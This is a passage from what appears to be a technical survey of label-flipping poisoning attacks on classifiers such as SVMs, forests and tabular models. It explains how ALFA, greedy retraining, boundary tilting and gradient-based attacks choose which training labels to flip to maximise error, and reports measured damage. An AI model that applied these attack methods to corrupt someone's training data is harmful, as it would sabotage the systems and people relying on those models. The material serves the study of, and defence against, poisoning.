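$$\min_{z}\ \Big[\sum_i \ell\big(y_i', f_z(x_i)\big) + \lambda\|f_z\|^2\Big] - \sum_i \ell\big(y_i', f(x_i)\big).$$

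The learner already minimises the first bracket, so the attacker and the learner now have the same objective for $f_z$, and the two levels of optimisation reduce to one. However, the formula no longer includes clean error. The method assumes that a classifier that fits very wrong labels will also do badly on correct ones. This isn't guaranteed, because a flexible classifier might fit the wrong labels in small pockets and stay right everywhere else.

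The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the original labels. For each example, record the hinge loss with its true label (the old unflipped loss) and the loss it would have with the wrong one (the old flipped loss).
2. Set the new losses to zero for the time being, and choose the set of flips that minimises the objective.
3. Train an SVM on the labels with those flips, and record the new flipped and unflipped losses of every example.
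4. Choose the flips again, using the new losses.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the flips stop changing, then round off any fractions and flip the labels.

Choosing the flips is simpler than it sounds. With the classifier held fixed, flipping example $i$ changes the objective by

$$s_i = (\text{new flipped loss} - \text{old flipped loss}) - (\text{new unflipped loss} - \text{old unflipped loss}),$$

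so the attacker sorts the examples by this score and flips the lowest ones first. Take three examples, with all margins measured against the true label:

| Margin before | Margin after | Flipped loss, old → new | Unflipped loss, old → new | Score in first pass | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 2 | −3 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 |

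For the second example, the score after retraining is $(0-3)-(2-0) = -5$. For the third it is $(1.2-1.5)-(0.8-0.5) = -0.6$.

In the first pass, the new losses are all zero, so the score is the old unflipped loss minus the old flipped loss. This score is $-(1+m)$ for an example with a margin $m$ of at least 1 and $-2m$ for one with a margin between −1 and 1. It falls as the margin grows, so ALFA's first pass flips the examples with the largest margins, as furthest-first does.

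ALFA improves on that rule in its later passes. Once the new losses are included, the score measures how far an example's margin has fallen since the attack began. (When both margins lie between −1 and 1, the score is exactly twice that amount.) The example with a margin of 3 was the first choice initially, but the boundary near it hasn't moved, so flipping its label achieves nothing and ALFA uses the flip elsewhere. The example with a margin of 2 is now on the wrong side of the boundary, so its flipped label agrees with the new classifier and helps hold the boundary in place.

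The procedure alternates between training the classifier and re-choosing the flips. Neither step can raise the objective, so the procedure converges. It may converge on a mediocre set of flips, though, because each pass starts from the boundary the last one produced, and a different starting set might have led to a boundary that was worse for the learner.

Step 5 rounds because Xiao, Xiao and Eckert let the attacker flip a fraction of a label during the search. Whole-number problems are hard in general, and allowing fractions turns the choice of flips into a linear programme. If every flip costs the same, the best solution, apart from ties, has no fractions and fully flips the $L$ labels with the lowest scores. With unequal costs, at most one label needs to be partly flipped, when the budget runs out partway through it. The 2012 pseudocode has a mistake in the rounding step. It keeps flipping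 labels while the sum of their fractions is within the budget, but the linear programme already limits the sum of all the fractions to the budget, so a literal implementation would flip every label. The 2015 version of ALFA flips the first $L$ and stops.

ALFA usually needed 5 to 10 rounds and took about 3 seconds on 300 examples. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call the flips it finds "near-optimal". That may well be true, but they had abandoned the exhaustive search, so they had no optimum to compare the flips with.

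### A faster version for tabular data

*Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) introduces Falfa, which keeps ALFA's goal but applies it to neural networks and other models that output a probability. These models minimise cross-entropy, which is the same as the logistic loss when there are two classes.

If $p_i$ is the original model's probability that example $i$ belongs to class 1 and $p_i'$ is the retrained model's, the objective adds

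$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \ln\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'}$$

for every example that the attacker labels as class 1, and nothing for the others. So it pays to move an example into class 1 if its log-odds have risen since the attack began, and out of class 1 if they have fallen. A probability that drops from 0.9 to 0.6, for instance, takes the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41, and makes that example a better candidate for relabelling as class 0 than one that drops from 0.6 to 0.5. This is ALFA's rule again, with log-odds in place of hinge losses.

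Falfa starts from random flips, then repeatedly retrains and solves a linear programme for the new labels. It can't start with furthest-first, because before any retraining the two models are identical and every term is zero.

The flip budget limits the sum of $|y_i' - y_i|$, with labels written as 0 and 1. Absolute values aren't linear, so to use a linear programme, Chang and colleagues replace each one with an equivalent expression, $y_i' - y_i$ when the true label is 0 and $y_i - y_i'$ when it is 1. Their text gives the signs correctly, but their printed algorithm reverses them. The printed constraint therefore requires minus the number of flips to stay below the budget, which is always true, so it doesn't limit the attack.

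Falfa needed 2 rounds on average, while ALFA needed more than 5. On the slowest dataset, which covers about 1,200 people's contraceptive choices, Falfa took 22.4 seconds and ALFA took 405.8. On the dataset where their times were closest, they took 5.3 and 7.4 seconds. Chang and colleagues partly attribute Falfa's speed to the fact that ALFA's linear programme lists every example twice, once with each label. This advantage can't last, because with equal costs a sort gives the same answer as either programme and takes almost no time. The comparison also ran ALFA on an RBF-kernel SVM and Falfa on a neural network, so the timings partly reflect the models. At a flip rate of 10%, each method did the most damage, or tied for the most, on seven of the ten datasets.

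### Trying out flips by retraining

A more direct approach is to retrain the classifier for every candidate flip, which is how Paudice and colleagues make greedy selection effective. Their attacker flips one label, trains a classifier, measures its loss on the validation set, then restores the label and tries the next. After trying every example, the attacker keeps the flip that gave the highest loss and repeats the process with the remaining examples. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had dismissed greedy selection as ineffective, but they were considering an attacker who looks only at the current classifier.

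For $m$ training examples and $p$ flips, this takes

$$m + (m-1) + \dots + (m-p+1) = pm - \frac{p(p-1)}{2}$$

retrainings. That is 1,810 for 20 flips among 100 examples, the size of training set that Paudice and colleagues used, and 5,810 for 20 flips among 300. Chang and colleagues describe the method as going through all combinations of labels, which is unfair to it, as 100 examples have about $5 \times 10^{20}$ combinations of 20. But the cost still climbs quickly. For 1,000 flips among 10,000 examples it comes to 9.5 million retrainings, which is tolerable for a linear classifier and out of the question for a large neural network.

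The greedy attacker knows the exact effect of each possible next flip, but it never reverses a flip and misses flips that only work together. It can therefore do poorly against Diochnos's learner, which gives each group of 20 examples its majority label. The first nine flips in any group change nothing, so an attacker counting errors sees no difference between candidates and may scatter its whole budget across different groups. Paudice and colleagues measure the hinge loss instead, which helps because the loss changes as the boundary moves, even before any prediction changes.

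Xiao, Biggio and colleagues address the problem with an attack they call correlated clusters, which builds several sets of flips in parallel. It starts with a number of single flips chosen at random. For each one, it tries a random selection of further changes, retraining every time and counting the classifier's errors on the training examples with their original labels. It then makes the most harmful change it has found, adds the result to the collection as a new set, and discards the least harmful set. If a set grows beyond $L$ flips, the attack reverses the flip whose removal reduces the damage least, so it can undo earlier choices, which the greedy attack cannot do.

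The correlated clusters attack retrains the classifier about $L+1$ times for each new set of flips, because it tests each possible further flip with probability $L/n$. In a comparison of attacks, it stood out for the damage it did but was much slower than the others. On two of the five real datasets, ALFA and boundary tilting did similar damage in far less time.

### Tilting the boundary

The boundary-tilting attack goes back to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011). It also retrains repeatedly, but only on sets of flips that are likely to work. The 2011 version kept the set that gave the highest test error, while a 2015 version by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues keeps the set that turns the boundary by the largest angle. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around a point on the boundary, the angle determines how many predictions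 change. A turn of 36 degrees, a fifth of a half-circle, changes 20% of them. Real data is rarely spread this evenly, so the angle is only a rough guide to the error.

Flips turn the boundary only if their pulls along it don't cancel. Suppose the boundary is vertical and passes through the origin, with positive examples on the right. A positive example at $(5, 3)$ pulls the weight vector $w$ towards $(5, 3)$, and after a flip it pulls towards $(-5, -3)$. If the attacker also flips a negative example at $(-5, 3)$, it pulls towards $(-5, 3)$. The total is $(-10, 0)$, which points directly opposite to $w$ and so doesn't turn it. Flipping a negative example at $(-5, -3)$ instead gives a total of $(-10, -6)$, which tilts the boundary.

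The attack finds such combinations by drawing a random second boundary and favouring positive examples on its positive side and negative examples on its negative side. It gives every example the score

$$v_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{\max}} - 0.1\,m_i - 0.1\,u_i,$$

where $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest weight the SVM allows, $m_i$ is the example's margin under the trained SVM, and $u_i$ is its margin under the random one, both scaled so that the largest is 1. The attacker flips the $L$ examples with the lowest scores, retrains and measures the angle, then repeats all this with new random boundaries. The first term matters most. It is 0 for examples with a margin above 1, which play no part in the SVM's solution, and 1 for examples inside the margin or on the wrong side. The attack therefore prefers examples that the classifier gets comfortably right, much as furthest-first does, and uses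 the random boundary to choose among them.

The printed formula for the final choice has an error. It maximises the cosine of the angle between the old and new weight vectors, but the cosine is largest, at 1, when the boundary hasn't turned at all. An attack that followed the formula would keep its least harmful set of flips. The text makes clear that the aim is a large angle, so the formula should minimise the cosine.

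### Following the gradient

Retraining the classifier shows the effect of only one set of flips at a time. A single gradient computation estimates the effect of changing each label, but the gradient isn't defined for labels that can only be +1 or −1. Gradient attacks therefore let labels take values in between during the search.

For SVMs, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues calculate how a very small change in each label affects the trained weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$, and use that to calculate how it affects the loss on the original labels. The attacker moves all the labels a small step in the direction that raises this loss, retrains, and repeats. At regular intervals, the attacker converts the labels that have moved furthest into real flips, resets the others and continues, allowing one more flip each time. With 200 steps and 20 flips, the interval is 10 steps.

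The calculation assumes that a small change leaves every example in the same position relative to the margin: beyond it, exactly on it, or inside it. The gradient is therefore zero for any example beyond the margin. Such an example has no weight in the SVM's solution, so changing its label slightly has no effect, although flipping it completely could have a large one. Furthest-first would choose these examples, but this attack can change their labels only after other changes have brought the boundary close to them.

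Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, use a simpler gradient and a different goal. Their attacker picks a target classifier with weights $w^*$ and tries to make the trained weights $w$ point the same way, by maximising

$$U = \frac{w \cdot w^*}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|}.$$

The target can be any classifier, such as a spam filter that lets one spammer's messages through. For an availability attack, Zhao and colleagues train the target on the same data with every label inverted. For a linear SVM, this gives the original classifier with its sign reversed, so $w^* = -w_0$, where $w_0$ is the original weight vector. Making the learned weight vector point towards $w^*$ then means turning it as far as possible from $w_0$, which is also the goal of boundary tilting. This comparison ignores the offset $b$, which Zhao and colleagues include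 in the weight vector.

The attack gives each example a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and starts these off at random. In each round it:

1. moves the $z_i$ a small step in the direction that increases $U$;
2. cuts them back to between 0 and 1, and shrinks them if their sum exceeds the budget;
3. flips the labels with the largest $z_i$, and retrains.

For the first of these steps, the attacker has to know how $w$ depends on the labels. In a linear model $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i' x_i$, and Zhao and colleagues take the effect of label $i$ to be $\alpha_i x_i$. This ignores that retraining also changes the $\alpha_i$. Retraining in every round corrects the current position, but the direction of the next step still contains this error. For SVMs the gradient is again zero where the margin is above 1, but the random start flips some of those examples anyway, and Zhao and colleagues used the best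 of 50 runs. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem of zero gradients, because every example has some weight.

Because each round trains only one linear classifier, the method can handle larger datasets than ALFA. It also works for logistic regression, SVMs with a squared loss, and some kernels, including the RBF kernel, which Zhao and colleagues approximate with finitely many sine and cosine features. On artificial data, the method mostly flipped the labels of extreme points in two clusters, and it chose much the same points for every model attacked. *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021) later proposed another gradient-based label attack for two-class problems.

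### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

An attacker may not need to know which model the learner uses if attacks on different models choose similar flips. Zhao and colleagues tested this by computing flips against one model, the substitute, and training other models on the altered data. The attacker had the complete training set and could flip 30% of the labels. The table gives the accuracy of four kinds of victim model after the attack, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

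| Dataset | Substitute | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | RBF SVM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (credit) | Linear SVM | 40% | 55% | 49% | 39% |
| Australian (credit) | RBF SVM | 82% | 78% | 55% | 48% |
| Spambase | Linear SVM | 45% | 47% | 55% | 35% |
| Spambase | RBF SVM | 83% | 81% | 54% | 78% |
| Skin | Linear SVM | 56% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| Skin | RBF SVM | 94% | 90% | 38% | 58% |

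Flips chosen against a linear SVM seriously damaged every victim in the table. Flips chosen against an RBF SVM damaged other RBF SVMs but had little effect on linear ones, which were still 94% accurate on the Skin data. A likely reason is that a linear model can only go wrong over large regions, so an attack on it has to flip labels consistently across such a region, and that misleads flexible models too. An attack on an RBF SVM can instead flip small local clusters of labels, which a linear model averages out. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model is therefore better off assuming it is linear.

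Some of the other results look like artefacts. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, scored between 69% and 71% in 14 of the 15 tests, whichever substitute the attacker used. For availability attacks, Zhao and colleagues define accuracy as the share of training examples classified correctly. A classifier that looks up the single nearest neighbour will find the example itself, return its label, and be right on the 70% of examples whose labels are intact. If that is what happened, these scores can't be used to judge how well nearest-neighbour classifiers resist the attack, and the accuracies in the table don't translate directly into clean test error.

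The transfer results also show that these attacks fall short of optimal. On the Skin data, flips designed for the linear SVM reduced its accuracy to 56%, but flips designed for the squared-loss SVM reduced it to 46%. On the Australian data, the RBF SVM had 55% accuracy under flips designed for it and 49% under flips designed for the linear SVM. In both cases, an attacker who knew the victim exactly and took the best of 50 runs still missed a more damaging set of flips within the same budget.

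The table below sets out what each method requires and where it cuts corners. All of them except random flipping need the training data.

| Method | What else the attacker must know | What it computes | What it approximates or ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | A chance selection | The effect of the flips |
| Nearest-first, furthest-first | A classifier trained on the data | Each example's distance from the current boundary | How the boundary moves on retraining |
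| ALFA | The SVM's kernel and settings | Labels that suit the retrained SVM and not the original | Clean error, which it never measures |
| Falfa | A model trained with cross-entropy | The same, from changes in log-odds | Clean error; the result may depend on the random start |
| Greedy retraining | The learning algorithm, and a validation set | The exact effect of each possible next flip | Flips that work only in combination |
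| Correlated clusters | The learning algorithm | Errors after retraining on many sets of flips | All the sets it doesn't happen to try |
| Boundary tilting | The SVM's kernel and settings | The largest turn among randomly guided sets | Error, for which the angle stands in |
| Continuous labels | The SVM's kernel and settings | How the loss responds to small label changes | Whole flips of examples beyond the margin |
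| Projected gradient | The victim's model, or a substitute | Steps towards a target classifier | Changes in the training weights $\alpha_i$ |

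## Measured accuracy losses on linear models, kernel machines and forests

The accuracy lost at a given flip rate depends heavily on how the labels to flip are chosen. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert showed this on two artificial datasets, one with a straight border between the classes and one with a parabolic border. They flipped 20 of the 100 training labels and tested each SVM on 800 other points.

| Data and model | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
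|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight border, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic border, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic border, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

With a linear SVM and a straight border, random flips raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points and ALFA raised it by 20. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that random flips hardly change the error rate, which fits the straight border better than the parabola, where random flips added 4 to 5 points. Random flips did less harm than nearest-first in three of the four rows, although they call nearest-first the least effective strategy. They mention no repetitions for this experiment, so another draw of 100 points might well have changed the order of the weaker attacks. Another draw would have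 been much less likely to close the 28-point gap between furthest-first and ALFA in the last row.

The linear SVM is wrong 23.5% of the time on the parabolic data even without an attack, because no straight line can follow the curve. ALFA turned its boundary by almost 90 degrees and raised the error to 48%, barely better than guessing. This is the highest error in the table, but the increase is smaller than the RBF SVM's because the linear SVM had less accuracy to lose.

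### How many flips it takes to ruin an SVM

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert counted the label flips needed to raise an SVM's error to 50% on ten real datasets, with training sets of 100, 200 and 300 examples. The flip rates below are averages over the datasets.

| Model and flips | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, random | 39.6% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Linear SVM, furthest-first | 29.7% | 27.5% | 26.6% |
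| Linear SVM, ALFA | 29.5% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| RBF SVM, random | 17.5% | 26.9% | 31.9% |
| RBF SVM, furthest-first | 11.4% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
| RBF SVM, ALFA | 8.0% | 11.0% | 12.6% |

Nearest-first did very poorly here, needing between 46% and 72% of labels flipped on average. Against linear SVMs, ALFA was no better than flipping the furthest examples first. With 200 examples and a linear kernel, furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four datasets and tied on a fifth, although Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs the fewest with either kernel. On a sixth dataset, dna, even random flipping needed fewer flips than ALFA.

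The number of flips needed to ruin a linear SVM grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. For an RBF SVM it grows faster. ALFA needed 8 flips on average among 100 examples, but 38 among 300. An RBF SVM relies on nearby examples, so a flipped label in a sparse dataset may have no correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert similarly argue that the RBF kernel is vulnerable because it spreads the examples thinly over a space with infinitely many dimensions, where one flip can change the boundary a lot.

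That explanation is plausible, but much of the difference arose because several of the RBF SVMs were poor classifiers before the attack. On the datasets connect-4, covtype and ijcnn1, the plotted error is never below 35%, even with no flips. With 200 examples, ALFA ruined these three at flip rates of 5.3%, 2.2% and 8.4%. On dna, gisette and satimage, where the SVM started far more accurate, ALFA needed 17% to 22%. On covtype, two or three random flips among 100 labels were enough to ruin the SVM, which is hard to explain unless it was already close to guessing.

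The settings probably contributed to this. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave the penalty for training errors the same weight on every dataset. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later used cross-validation to choose that weight, and the width of the RBF kernel, separately for each of five real datasets. They drew 500 examples from each for training and 500 for testing. With these better settings, linear and RBF SVMs lost accuracy at similar rates. When 20% of the labels were flipped, the four optimised attacks brought the error close to 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly got it to 30%. (This is a summary of ten plots, and furthest-first did better than that suggests against linear SVMs.)

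Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also tested earlier theoretical advice to use bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit the influence of any single example, however extreme its features. On the artificial data, the RBF kernel gave no protection against label flips and sometimes made the damage worse. Bounded kernels should help against extreme examples like the ten far points in the one-feature example, but a label-flipping attacker doesn't need those if many ordinary examples, flipped together, can bend a curved boundary.

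### Kernel width and regularisation

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports more recent measurements for an RBF SVM trained on 500 points from Moon, a dataset of two interlocking crescents. Without an attack, the SVM's test error was 3.2%.

| Flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest-first | 4.3% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| ALFA | 5.4% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
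| Boundary tilting | 6.1% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Greedy retraining | 3.3% | 8.2% | 17.8% |

Furthest-first did as well here as the elaborate attacks, although it had done poorly against RBF SVMs before. The difference may be that it measured distance from a linear classifier's boundary, not from the SVM's own. The points furthest from a straight line lie next to one another at the edges of the data, so the attack relabels whole regions. The SVM then learns the wrong class for those regions, and the error is close to the flip rate. To cause more error, an attacker has to spread the flips more thinly, as in Diochnos's example of groups.

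Two settings govern how closely an RBF SVM follows its training labels. The first, $C$, is the weight on training errors relative to the penalty on large weights, and it also caps the weight $\alpha_i$ of any one example. The second, $\gamma$, controls how fast similarity fades with distance. One would expect high values of both to help the attacker, because the SVM then fits small clusters of flipped labels. The measurements with furthest-first flips are less tidy:

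| Settings | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C=10$, $\gamma=0.5$ | 4.8% | 12.2% | 34.9% |
| $C=10$, $\gamma=1$ | 3.2% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| $C=100$, $\gamma=10$ | 3.6% | 12.6% | 30.7% |

The smoothest SVM, in the first row, lost the most accuracy at a flip rate of 25%. Smoothness doesn't help when the attacker relabels whole regions, because a smooth boundary will follow a large block of wrong labels and may also misclassify the points beside it. The last row changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show the effect of each one separately.

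The length of training also affects the error. These SVMs were trained by gradient steps over 500 rounds, and under attack they tended to get worse towards the end. With 15% of labels flipped, the lowest error during training was 10.8% and the final error was 17.7%. With 20% flipped, the lowest was 16.0% and the final was 22.9%. The SVMs apparently learned the broad pattern first and the flipped labels later. An operator could stop training near the lowest error only by checking the model against examples with trustworthy labels.

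### The number of features

Paudice and colleagues used their greedy attack to flip 20% of the labels in a linear classifier's 100 training examples. Over ten random splits, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data (30 features), 4.5 on the email dataset Spambase (54 features), and 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 (784 features).

The damage increases with the number of features. One reason to expect this is that a linear classifier with more features than training examples can usually fit every label, including the wrong ones. However, three datasets are weak evidence for this trend, and the ratio of error after an attack to error before it is a poor guide for the digits 1 and 7, which are easy to tell apart. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, an RBF SVM misclassified 0.8% of these digits before an attack and 8.0%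 after one that flipped 10% of the training labels, a tenfold increase but a rise of only 7.2 percentage points.

A larger training set doesn't necessarily prevent these losses. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained on 8,000 MNIST images of the ten handwritten digits and tested on 2,000. They repeated this with Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. They chose examples uniformly at random and gave each a random wrong label, so although they call this an attack, it measures the effect of careless labelling.

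| Data and model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 10.0% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 17.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 16.0% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% |
| MNIST, random forest | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 17.1% | 19.0% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 23.4% | 28.5% | 30.0% | 29.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 15.5% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 15.7% |

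Logistic regression lost 7 points on MNIST, probably because 8,000 training images are too few. With enough data, random flips shouldn't do lasting harm. A linear classifier for 784 pixels and ten classes has 7,850 adjustable weights, nearly one per training image, which let it fit flipped labels. The linear SVM's high error on the original labels suggests that it was already overfitting. All figures come from a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images the standard error is about half a point for the forest on MNIST and one point for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST. That is enough to explain why some errors fall as the flip rate rises.

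*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* also reports that an RBF SVM trained on 20,000 film reviews lost only 5.3 points of accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, with error rising from 8.9% to 14.2%. Two details of the set-up weaken this result as evidence that large datasets are safe. The 768 features came from a language model that had been trained on the same reviews with their correct labels, so they already separated positive reviews from negative ones. And the attack flipped the reviews for which that model's loss had the steepest gradient. Those are mostly reviews that were hard for the model to classify, so the attack resembles nearest-first, the weakest rule in most tests.

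### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features and gives it the majority label of the training examples that followed the same path. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. In Khan and Abusaqer's results, the forests lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at every flip rate, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

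Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, got the opposite ranking. They classified 8,054 malware samples into seven families and flipped labels at random within each family. The forest lost accuracy almost in proportion to the flip rate, up to about 60%. The SVM, which began at about 96% accuracy, was virtually unchanged at 60% and only collapsed after 70%. (One passage of the paper describes flipping the test labels, which would make the figures meaningless. The experimental section describes flipping training labels, and the SVM's steady accuracy is possible only in that case.)

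An SVM can tolerate 60% wrong labels with seven families because the right label can still be the most common one in each family. If flipped labels are spread evenly across the six wrong families, 40% of a family's samples keep the right label and only 10% get each wrong one. The right label remains the most common until the flip rate reaches six sevenths, or about 86%, compared with 50% when there are two classes.

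Why the forest did badly on the malware is less clear. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before, so one would expect them to fit the flipped labels. Two popular versions, XGBoost and LightGBM, did lose accuracy much as the forest did, but ordinary gradient boosting, which they refine, did far better. When such similar methods differ this much, their settings probably matter more than the type of model. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on the smaller malware families, because one family makes up 54% of the samples and the smallest has just 53 members.

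The most detailed figures for forests come from *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), which uses two-class data and deliberately simple label flips that don't depend on the model.

| Data | Training examples | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 1,628 | 8.1% | 11.6% | 15.7% | 24.2% | 30.5% |
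| Android malware | 11,607 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 23.8% |

On a third dataset, Spambase, the error rose from 5.1% to 11.2% at a flip rate of 20%. These forests lost 6 to 8 percentage points of accuracy at a rate that barely affected Khan and Abusaqer's forests, and the losses accelerated as the rate increased.

A simple model accounts for both patterns. Suppose that each prediction amounts to a vote among five similar training examples, all correctly labelled before random flips. With two classes, the vote goes wrong if at least three of the five labels are flipped. At a flip rate of 20%, the chance of that is

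$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 5.8\%.$$

The chance of a wrong result is 16.3% at a 30% flip rate and 23.5% at 35%. The forest on the Android data lost 6.6, 16.1 and 22.6 points at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 35%, a surprisingly close match for such a crude model. At 10%, the model predicts a loss of 0.9 points, but the forest lost 2.3. With ten classes, the flipped labels are spread over nine wrong classes and rarely match one another, so the chance of a wrong result at a 20% flip rate falls to about 1.4% if ties are broken at random.

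Random flips may understate the danger of a deliberate attack. In the same model, with two classes and 20% of the labels flipped, an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can put three flips into one of every three groups of five and none into the other two. This spoils a third of the groups, compared with 5.8% when the flips are random.

Decision trees are harder to attack efficiently because their training gives no gradient to follow. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, present what they describe as the first attack to exploit how trees learn. They point out that earlier experiments on trees used attacks that ignore the training process and may therefore underestimate the attacker. Like Paudice and colleagues' method, theirs tries out flips greedily, but it retrains only the part of the tree that a flip affects. That part is usually small and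 deep in the tree, where each split (a test that divides the examples) is based on few examples. In one of their illustrations, a split divides 11 examples with an information gain (the reduction in uncertainty about the label) of 0.16. One flip cuts this to 0.05, so training might well choose a different split. On public datasets, their attacks beat existing ones in damage, speed or both. The good results for forests under random flips therefore don't show that forests resist deliberate attacks.

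Some newer models for tabular data are not trained on the task. They read the labelled examples when they make a prediction, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, gave two of these models 2,000 rows of network traffic and relabelled some of the malicious rows as benign. At a 10% flip rate, both models had error rates below 1%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5's error rate was 1.1% and TabICL's was 11.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over five trials. Resistance in one model is therefore weak evidence of resistance in the other, even though the two work in similar ways.

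### Comparison with twice the flip rate

The table sets the main measurements beside $2r$, twice the flip rate. The theoretical ceiling adds $e_0$, the error of the best candidate rule.

| Source and data | Model | Training examples | Flips | Flip rate | Error before → after | $2r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, straight border | Linear SVM | 100 | ALFA | 20% | 1.8% → 21.8% | 40% |
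| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, parabolic border | RBF SVM | 100 | ALFA | 20% | 5.1% → 40.8% | 40% |
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, covtype | RBF SVM | 200 | ALFA | 2.2% | 35% or more → 50% | 4.4% |
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, satimage | RBF SVM | 200 | ALFA | 22.3% | Low → 50% | 44.6% |
| Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, parabolic border | RBF SVM | 200 | Correlated clusters | 10% | 2.5% → 21.75% | 20% |
| Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, five real datasets | Linear and RBF SVM | 500 | Four optimised attacks | 20% | Varies → almost 50% | 40% |
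| Paudice and colleagues, three datasets | Linear, hinge loss | 100 | Greedy | 20% | 2.8 to 6.0 times as high | 40% |
| *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Moon | RBF SVM | 500 | Furthest-first | 20% | 3.2% → 22.9% | 40% |
| Khan and Abusaqer, MNIST | Logistic regression | 8,000 | Random | 20% | 10.0% → 17.0% | 40% |
| Khan and Abusaqer, MNIST | Linear SVM | 8,000 | Random | 20% | 16.0% → 21.0% | 40% |
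| Khan and Abusaqer, MNIST | Random forest | 8,000 | Random | 20% | 5.3% → 6.0% | 40% |
| *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Android | Random forest | 11,607 | Simple | 20% | 1.2% → 7.8% | 40% |

Several optimised attacks exceeded the theoretical ceiling of $2r$. This doesn't refute the theory, partly because the ceiling doesn't apply to SVMs, which minimise the hinge loss. The comparison would be only approximate even for a learner that minimises the number of training errors.

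The first problem is the starting error, which was already most of the 50% on covtype before the attack. Adding the starting error to $2r$ is only a rough correction, because the error of a trained classifier isn't $e_0$. For the linear SVM on the parabolic data, the 23.5% arises mostly because a straight line can't separate the classes well, so it is a fair stand-in for $e_0$. The ceiling then becomes 63.5%, which is too high to rule anything out. For the RBF SVM on the same data, a suitable curve could classify almost all points correctly, and the 5.1% error comes mainly from training on only 100 points.

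The second problem is that shortage of data. The ceiling limits mistakes on the training examples, and it carries over to new inputs only if the training set is large enough. In the earlier example, Angluin and Laird's formula required thousands of examples, while most of the optimised attacks were on training sets of 100 to 500. The random flips give some idea of the effect. With unlimited data they would not harm an error-counting learner, but on 100 points they raised the RBF SVM's error from 5.1% to 9.4%. A larger training set would also reduce the damage from optimised flips, though nobody has measured by how much.

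When the error stays far below $2r$, either the data are easy or the attack is weak, and one measurement isn't enough to tell which. On the digits 1 and 7, boundary tilting with 10% of the labels flipped raised an RBF SVM's error to 3.0%, while $2r$ was 20%. A cruder attack on the same SVM, which flipped a random half of the examples with the largest weights $\alpha_i$, raised it to 8.0%. So at least 5 points of the 17-point gap arose because boundary tilting was a weak attack here.

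## Overall damage compared with damage to one class or one prediction

So far, damage has meant how often a classifier is wrong across all inputs, but many attackers have narrower goals. The Gmail spammers needed spam to be classified as legitimate mail, and a loan applicant might want to change a single decision. Researchers call both kinds of attack "targeted", though they also use the word for several other things.

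### What "targeted" means

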